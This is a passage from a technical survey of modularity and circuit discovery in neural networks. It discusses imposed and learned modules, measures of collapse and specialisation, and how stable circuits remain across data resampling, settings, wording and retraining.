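| Approach | Function named in advance | Data labelled or grouped | Number and size of modules | Routing or penalty | Judging what a module does |
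|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned masks | Yes | Examples of the subtask | Size depends on the penalty | Price of keeping a weight | Accuracy with the weights removed |
| Clustering by connections | No | None | Usually the number of groups | Only when training for clusters | Ablation |
| Energy limits and changes of coordinates | Separate variables, or two functions | Separate variables, or paired examples | Block sizes, for changes of coordinates | Energy penalties, or a limit on stretching | What each neuron encodes, or double dissociation |
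| Adapters | Usually | By task or language | Both | Fixed by label, or learned | Often assumed from the label |
| Mixtures of experts, as in EMO | No | Document boundaries | Both, and the range of pool sizes | Pool rule and load balancing | Accuracy of small groups, AI-written descriptions |
| Gradient routing | Yes | Labelled examples | Both | Which weights each label may update | Loss after deletion and retraining |
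| Sparse weights | Only to extract circuits | Hand-written tasks | Circuit size depends on the price of a node | Share of nonzero weights | Ablation, inspection by hand, AI-written functions |
| Parameter decomposition | No | None | Upper limit on the number of parts | Importance of each loss term | Ablation, AI-written labels |

When people don't choose a module's function before training, they often have to work out afterwards what it does. Ruder and colleagues point out in their survey that when a model learns its own routing, nobody knows what each module specialises in. By contrast, an engineer who trains an adapter on Quechua has at least a rough idea of what it does.

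### A test with known rules

It is hard to tell whether training can replace these decisions, because nobody knows the correct way to divide ordinary data. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore generated data from rules they had written themselves. Each task had between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest tasks, rule c turns two numbers into an output:

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

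If rule 1 has α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs 1 and 2 give 0. If rule 2 has α = 0.5 and β = 3, the same inputs give 6.5. In other tasks, suited to attention or recurrent networks, the rules determined which tokens to look up or how to update a memory at each step. The input always included the label of the rule that applied.

Mittal and colleagues compared four kinds of network with roughly equal numbers of parameters:

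- An undivided network received the numbers and the label and had no modules.
- A network with fully learned routing had one module per rule. Each module used the numbers and the label to compute an output and a score, and the network added up the outputs, weighted by the scores.
- A network with label-only routing computed the scores from the label alone. Training still had to work out which module should handle which rule.
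- In a network with given routing, the researchers assigned each rule to its own module.

If they are large enough, the first three networks can compute anything the fourth can. The learned routers could therefore have found the correct assignment, and any failure to find it comes from training.

### Measuring collapse and specialisation

Suppose there are R equally common rules and R modules, and p(m) is the average share of the routing that goes to module m. Mittal and colleagues measure module collapse in two ways:

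C_average = R/(R − 1) × Σ max(0, 1/R − p(m))

C_worst = 1 − R × min p(m)

The first measure adds up how far each underused module falls short of an equal share, and the second depends only on the least-used module. Both are 0 when the network uses all modules equally and 1 when it uses only one.

Equal use doesn't guarantee that the modules do different jobs, so specialisation needs its own measure:

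S = 1 − I(m; r) / log R

I(m; r) is the mutual information between modules and rules, which measures how much knowing the rule reduces uncertainty about which module is active. S is 0 if every rule has its own module and 1 if the choice of module is independent of the rule.

For example, suppose two of four modules handle one rule each, a third handles two rules and the fourth handles none. The shares are 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 0, so C_average is 4/3 × 1/4 = 0.33 and C_worst is 1. The mutual information is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so S is 0.25. A router that chose modules at random would have no collapse, but its S would be 1.

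Mittal and colleagues used two more measures of specialisation. One compares the network's assignment of rules to modules with the nearest one-to-one assignment. The other checks whether the use of modules changes correspondingly when some rules become more common.

### Correct routing helps, but training rarely finds it

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks, varying the number of rules, network size, task and random seed. The table shows how often each kind of network performed best.

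| Network | Who or what assigns rules to modules | Share of first places |
|---|---|---|
| Given routing | The researchers | 61.4% |
| Label-only routing | Training, from the label | 20.5% |
| Undivided | No modules | 10.8% |
| Fully learned routing | Training, from the label and the numbers | 7.3% |

Fully learned routing comes last in this table because the table counts only first places. It beat undivided networks in 59.6% of direct comparisons, usually by a small margin. It won 89.6% of the time on the simplest classification tasks, but only 44.4% of the time on attention tasks with numerical outputs when the test inputs were more widely spread and came in longer sequences than in training.

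Both kinds of learned routing suffered from collapse and incomplete specialisation, which got worse as the number of rules increased. Routing by label alone helped a little. The correct assignment also helped most when there were many rules. With only a few rules, undivided networks often did about as well as the modular ones, and sometimes better, without relying on specialisation.

The comparison between given and label-only routing is the most directly relevant to human input. Both routers had the same label, so fixing the routing added no information about the example. The researchers supplied only the assignment of rules to modules, and this made a large difference.

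But these experiments may have understated how well learned routing can work. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings, and they suggest load balancing as a possible remedy for collapse. They tested only soft routing, in which every module contributes to every output. They also gave every modular network exactly as many modules as there were rules, so no network had to discover the right number. And because they wrote the rules, they knew their assignment was correct, whereas a developer working with ordinary text can't know this about their own.

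### Later attempts to learn the division

Later studies confirm that a network can fail to learn a good division even when it can represent one. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (2022) used artificial, clustered data. A mixture of linear experts could have classified these data perfectly, but it didn't find the clusters. A mixture of nonlinear experts did, and its router learned to send each cluster to the right experts. Nonlinear experts aren't always enough, though, because Mittal and colleagues' modules were also nonlinear. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear modules, starts from the same problem. A designer can guarantee that modules will combine, but not that they will specialise.

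A correct division also seems to help with unfamiliar inputs. Qian and colleagues trained networks on tasks built from several separate functions. Networks with modular layers did about as well as the other networks on inputs like those in training, and much better on inputs outside the training range.

On real text, choosing the experts for every token by hand can make a model worse. *MoE Routing Testbed* used Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, such as Thai, Hebrew and Korean. When the researchers sent every token to the experts for its language, the model predicted text worse than with learned routing. It did best when they fixed the routing for about half of the tokens, the ones a classifier could most confidently match to a language, and let the router place the rest. Digits, punctuation and names appear in all eight languages, so assigning them to one language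 is arbitrary. Mittal and colleagues' tasks couldn't have this problem because every example followed a known rule.

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) revise this result most clearly in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. They divided one layer of an image classifier into four modules and kept only the most active module for each image. They then added a penalty much like ModuleFormer's, which favors confident but varied choices, and applied it to whole images instead of single tokens. The penalty doesn't use the image's class.

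With Rossigneux and Haroun's method, the mutual information between classes and modules was 0.649, out of a maximum of about 1.39 for four modules, compared with 0.036 in an ordinary network. Accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 57.8%. A network trained to cluster its weights, as in Golechha and colleagues, reached just 0.049. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a separate router with a load-balancing penalty. It did about as well as their method with four modules, but with 16 it reached 51.0% accuracy while their method reached 56.8%. This fits the earlier finding that learned routing gets harder as the number of modules grows.

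Their ablation results are less impressive. Removing a module lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on the classes that mostly used it and by 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0. When they divided the same layer of the ordinary network into blocks and removed the most active block for each class, the gap was 10.6. In the next layer the new method had a clear advantage, with a gap of about 18 points compared with 7. The penalty made the choice of module much more informative about the class, but in the first of these layers it hardly changed how much the loss of accuracy was concentrated in the classes that relied on the removed part.

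### Does reliance on people undermine the programme?

Someone could accept all these results and still object that modules which depend on people will explain little about large models. The objection assumes both that the partition people choose may not be the network's own and that human effort doesn't scale, so a method that works on a small network with a few named functions will be useless for a model with millions of features.

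The first premise has good support. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect similarity between the hidden states that determine routing to match human judgments of similarity. Mittal and colleagues' undivided networks also show that a network can do well on a task with a few clear rules without specialising by rule. A partition can therefore be correct for the data but describe a particular network poorly.

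However, the premise depends on a network having one partition of its own. Csordás and colleagues note that the modules analysts find depend on which function they choose, and that this choice can be broad or narrow. For example, "arithmetic" and "addition" could both correspond to real parts of the same network. The choice then determines which part the analyst looks for, but an ablation can still show that the part isn't there.

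The second premise is weaker now than it was a few years ago. Sun and Guyon observe that splitting a task into dissimilar subtasks usually requires expert knowledge of that task, and they hope automation will reduce the work and the bias people introduce. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time for each small circuit.

One reply is about removing a known capability, as in gradient routing. Naming the capability is the purpose there, so it doesn't matter whether an ordinary network would have had a module for it. This reply makes the first premise irrelevant to removal but doesn't affect the conclusion about explanation.

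Another reply is that weak signals can replace labels, as document boundaries do in EMO. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which a router sent each whole sequence of text to one expert, without task labels. Those experts tended to specialise in subjects instead of shallow features of grammar. This reply mainly addresses the second premise, because nobody has to label millions of documents. It also partly addresses the first, because the model learns which subjects go together during training. But the signal still contains a human grouping, and training with it produces a new model instead of explaining an existing one.

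AI models can also do some of the judging. They have described single weights in sparse models, though most of those weights failed the strictest test. Using AI models as judges answers the second premise but has no bearing on the first, because a model can describe an imposed part as easily as a natural one.

*RouterInterp* (2026), a study of routing in mixtures of experts, suggests that imposed modules can be useful even if they don't match a network's own. Researchers can enforce some modularity, see how the network responds, and use what they learn to build tools for finding hidden modules in dense networks. For now this is a hope, because the tools would still have to work on networks that nobody had divided into modules.

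The objection therefore fails against removal, and it is weaker than before against large-scale analysis. It still applies to anyone who trains a network with modules and presents those modules as an explanation of how ordinary networks work.

### Settings and standards of success

None of these replies removes the need to choose settings, which can determine whether modules form at all. Béna and Goodman found that specialisation appeared mostly in networks with scarce resources, so a designer may unintentionally prevent it by making a network larger. *MoE Routing Testbed* found that the amount of text over which expert use was balanced mattered more than the balancing method. As in EMO, balancing over more text left experts freer to specialise.

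A developer might not notice such an effect. *MoE Routing Testbed* repeated its 98 small training runs on an ordinary mix of training text, and the loss didn't reflect the differences in specialisation that were clear in the eight-language data. In a much larger model, balancing over more text did lower the loss. A developer who chose settings by comparing loss in small runs could therefore rule out a good design before building the large model.

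People also have to decide what counts as success. In the same layer, Rossigneux and Haroun's method shows a large improvement when measured by mutual information but almost none when measured by ablation. Mutual information is the right measure for someone who wants to predict which module an image will use, while ablation is right for someone who wants to remove a skill. Automated checks also depend on human standards, because someone sets the score that a description must reach. Sun and Guyon cite a similar argument about clustering, that no algorithm is best for every subject and that people should judge clusters by their intended use.

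## Do the same modules come back?

A repeated search may return a different module even if researchers fix every label, setting and standard in advance. Csordás and colleagues got nearly identical masks each time. But repeated runs of parameter decomposition matched poorly, and Drori's repeated pruning of one sparse model gave circuits that behaved differently on new sentences. Most direct measurements of stability are of circuits extracted from ordinary dense models.

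### How a cut-off magnifies noise

To find a circuit, researchers usually compare pairs of prompts. One common task, indirect object identification, uses sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Anna". A corrupted version changes the names so that "Anna" is no longer the right answer. Researchers run the model on the original prompt but give one connection the value it had on the corrupted prompt. The resulting change in the output is the connection's score for that pair.

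GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections at this level of detail, so testing them one at a time is slow. A faster method, edge attribution patching, multiplies the change in a connection's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. A widely used refinement, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. Researchers then average each connection's scores over the dataset and keep the connections with the largest averages.

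This cut can turn small fluctuations in the scores into different circuits. Suppose a circuit has room for 100 connections. Sixty score far above the rest, and another 80 are nearly tied for the remaining 40 places. If noise determines which of those 80 are included, circuits from two samples of data will have about 20 of them in common. The two circuits then share 80 of the 120 connections found in either one, an intersection over union of 0.67, even though no connection's average score has changed much.

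A connection's score varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores in GPT-2 Small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the fast estimates, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts still leaves a typical error of 10%, which is enough to change the order of connections with nearly equal scores.

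### New data, settings and wording

Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and naming a year later than a given one. They made 100 new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement, then repeated the search on each. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56. It was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, but they didn't paraphrase the agreement task, so the averages cover different tasks. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

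Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the year task, two combinations of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama, with only three in common. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. On indirect object identification, circuits of six and nine connections shared one, but both disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. Because these circuits reproduce the model so badly, they are weak evidence about whether a faithful circuit would be stable.

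Some of the noise comes from EAP-IG itself, according to Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average slope. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the path between the prompts, where the slope is 2, and then stays at 1 while the slope is −2. The average slope is zero, so the connection scores zero, although it raised the output by 2. The corrected method, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each step by the change in activation during that step:

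score = Σₖ slopeₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

In the example this gives 2 × 1 + (−2) × 0 = 2. To test CEAP, Wu and colleagues took four samples of 1,000 examples from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit using each sample, and compared all six pairs of circuits. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

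Wording still affected which circuit was found, even with better scoring. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each agreement sentence in GPT-2 Small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and almost not at all between them. Paraphrasing may have mattered less in Méloux and colleagues' study because they averaged scores over whole datasets, which can blend the circuits for several templates.

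Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. In one case, they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another sentence, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

They also tested Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, where a tight limit on connections might force different templates to share a circuit. Overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but so did overlap between different tasks, by a similar amount in one comparison. The models may simply have been reusing the same neurons for several unrelated computations.

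### What two analysts would report

*Explanation Multiplicity* measures how much the conclusions of competent analysts could differ. It studies only one task, indirect object identification, in one model, GPT-2 Small, and varies seven of the analyst's choices, including the measure of success. Of 15,840 combinations of these choices, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. The median pair of these circuits shared 4% of their connections.

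A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers the behaviour depends on and how many components it involves. The instability score is the probability that two randomly chosen combinations give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of circuits, and n_c is the number that lead to statement c. If six of ten circuits point to early layers and four to late ones, F = 1 − (30 + 12)/90 ≈ 0.53.

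Across all circuits, F was 0.73. The most common statement, at 41%, placed the behaviour in many components, mostly in early layers. The next most common, at 28%, placed it in a few components in late layers. Holding the measure of success constant lowered F to 0.59, while holding the sample of prompts constant made almost no difference.

Circuit size accounts for much of this disagreement, because a circuit with thousands of connections reaches nearly every component and one with ten can't. F was 0.27 among circuits of the same size and 0.42 among random circuits of matching sizes. The circuits therefore contain information about the model, but two analysts with circuits of the same size would still give different accounts about a quarter of the time.

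The functional measure checks whether two circuits get the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, but some agreement happens by chance. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It was only 0.015, from which *Explanation Multiplicity* concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

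I think this is weaker evidence about mechanisms than it seems. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were 51% accurate, about what guessing between two names would give. The largest were right 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples. A low kappa for these larger circuits mostly means that they made their few errors on different examples.

### Different connections, same computation

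Overlap compares circuits by membership (which connections they contain), not by function (what those connections compute). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested both with a copying task. The model sees five random tokens and a sixth, then ten others, then the first five again, and must produce the sixth. The researchers used four groups of tokens, from rare to common, plus a mixed control group. They drew three datasets for each group and extracted a circuit for each dataset in each of five sizes of Pythia, which gave 75 circuits.

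The table compares circuits from different draws of the same group. The last column gives a circuit's accuracy on another draw's data divided by its accuracy on its own draw's data.

| Model | Average overlap | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 1.017 |

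Accuracy alone can't establish that two circuits work the same way, so the researchers ran further tests. Connections that appeared in only one group's circuits helped with other groups' tokens 81% to 97% as much as with that group's tokens. In the four larger models, connections shared by at least three of the five groups recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. When the researchers swapped internal activations between prompts from different groups in those models, the output followed the prompt the activations came from at least 94% of the time.

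These tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

This is strong evidence that the copying circuits were interchangeable on the inputs tested. It doesn't contradict the template results, because the researchers changed how common the tokens were but kept the prompt's structure fixed. A smaller set of tests on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

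When a circuit's function stays the same but its connections vary, an analyst can describe what the circuit does but shouldn't present one list of connections as the only correct one. The alternative circuits could also make a skill hard to remove, since another might take over. Here, however, removing any one of the 75 circuits cut accuracy to below 0.5%, presumably because the circuits shared essential connections.

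Some uses of a circuit also depend little on exactly which parts it contains. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits to build steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Circuits found in Gemma-2-2B from two resampled datasets had an overlap of 0.77 on one task and 0.58 on another. The steering vectors built from them had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, because averaging over many features hides differences in the individual connections.

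### The same components every time

Another approach is to keep only components that nearly every search selects. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) started with 50 images of one class, such as crocodiles. They deleted each image with probability 0.6, searched for a circuit using the rest, and did this 1,000 times with new random deletions. A neuron enters the final circuit only if the evidence shows that its true selection rate is above 95%. Because the scores for each image can be stored, the procedure takes only 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search.

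The voting comes with a mathematical guarantee. Each search ignores any given image with probability 0.6, so changing that image affects at most 40% of searches. A neuron selected in more than 95% of them therefore keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. For a deletion probability p and a voting threshold τ, the number of images someone can add, remove or replace is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

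where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. For one GPT-2 task, the researchers raised p to 0.99 and got r = 59, but each search then used only about one of the 100 prompts.

Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged by such edits, but they prove only that each neuron keeps its majority. If someone reran the procedure on the edited images, a neuron could fall from 95% to 60% and drop out of the circuit.

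The circuits were very repeatable. The researchers ran the procedure 40 times for each of 100 ImageNet classes, and the average overlap was 0.973. But only the random deletions changed between runs, while the trained network and the images stayed the same. With 1,000 votes, a selection rate near 95% typically varies by just 0.7 percentage points, so high overlap is expected. The rediscovery test is more demanding because it repeats the search on images with unusual backgrounds, poses or weather. In that test, certified circuits overlapped more with the originals than ordinary circuits did.

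However, selecting the same neurons each time doesn't guarantee that the circuit has the right function. A scoring method with a consistent bias would select the same wrong neurons every time, and voting wouldn't correct the bias. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits in ResNet-101 were right 94% of the time and the full network 7%, so the circuits can't be reproducing what the network does with those images.

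The high accuracy may be partly due to the test, which used only images from each circuit's own class. A circuit that labelled everything "crocodile" would score 100%, and classifiers masked for one class can behave that way. This objection applies less to the language results. On ordinary prompts, certified circuits in GPT-2 Small matched the full model's perfect accuracy while using 38% to 75% fewer connections than uncertified circuits.

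In the worst case, neither a module's membership nor its function is stable. Drori's circuits are the clearest example. Méloux and colleagues' resampled circuits may be another, because their outputs differed from the full model's on 44% of prompts on average. An analyst with such results can't reliably say which connections matter or what they do. Keeping the connections that recur in most runs may help. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

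### Training the network again

A harder test is whether a newly trained network forms the same modules. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten versions of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed. All ten were 91% to 99% accurate on indirect object identification. The researchers replaced the outputs of a few attention heads with the same heads' outputs on a prompt with a different answer. A set of heads counted as sufficient if the model then switched to the other answer more than 90% of the time.

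One head was sufficient in two of the networks, four networks needed two heads, and three needed three. In the last network, the smallest set found had five. A head with a 91% success rate counts as sufficient and one with 89% doesn't, so small differences in success rate can change these counts. But the best single head succeeded 99.4% of the time in one network and 23.6% in another, a gap far too large for the cut-off to explain.

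Other networks were more alike. In each of five models with GPT-2's architecture, trained from different seeds, He and colleagues found that two heads were sufficient. Six of the seven small transformers that learned both rules in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used attention for copying and feedforward layers for memorised answers. Removing either kind of component from the later layers impaired one rule and spared the other. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar large-scale structure in four models trained from different seeds, though some of it developed differently.

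At a finer level, networks can differ almost completely. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) studied small networks that memorise their training examples first and generalise later. Across 32 seeds per task, a numerical fingerprint of the circuits had an average similarity of only 0.18 to 0.20, which is close to chance, although every pair was slightly positive. Han and colleagues found that tasks share neurons in similar patterns across language models. Together, these results suggest that the broad division of labour recurs more reliably than the parts that carry it out.

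Most of the eight approaches have not been fully tested for this. The main papers on learned masks, EMO, weight-sparse training and parameter decomposition do not report trying to match modules between separately trained networks. For clusters, changes of coordinates and adapters, retraining produced similar features or effects, but it has not been shown to produce the same parts. The question hardly applies to gradient routing, because people choose each module's location before training.

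### Continuing the training

Modules can also change while a network's accuracy stays nearly the same. He and colleagues examined 161 pairs of successive saved versions of the Pythia models between which accuracy moved by less than two percentage points. In 106 of these pairs, the smallest sufficient set of heads they found changed size at one or more of three cut-offs. In the run they followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from training step 20,000 onwards, while the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29% and the smallest set found grew from one head to five, with many reversals.

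The small networks that generalised late also kept reorganising after their test accuracy had risen. Half of the remaining change took a median of 350 further training steps, and 90% of it took between 1,250 and 1,850.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reviews work by Tigges and colleagues, who tracked circuits in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. Individual components changed during training, but the overall algorithm remained stable. An engineer who wants to edit particular heads would therefore need to find them again after further training, even if the description of the algorithm still holds.
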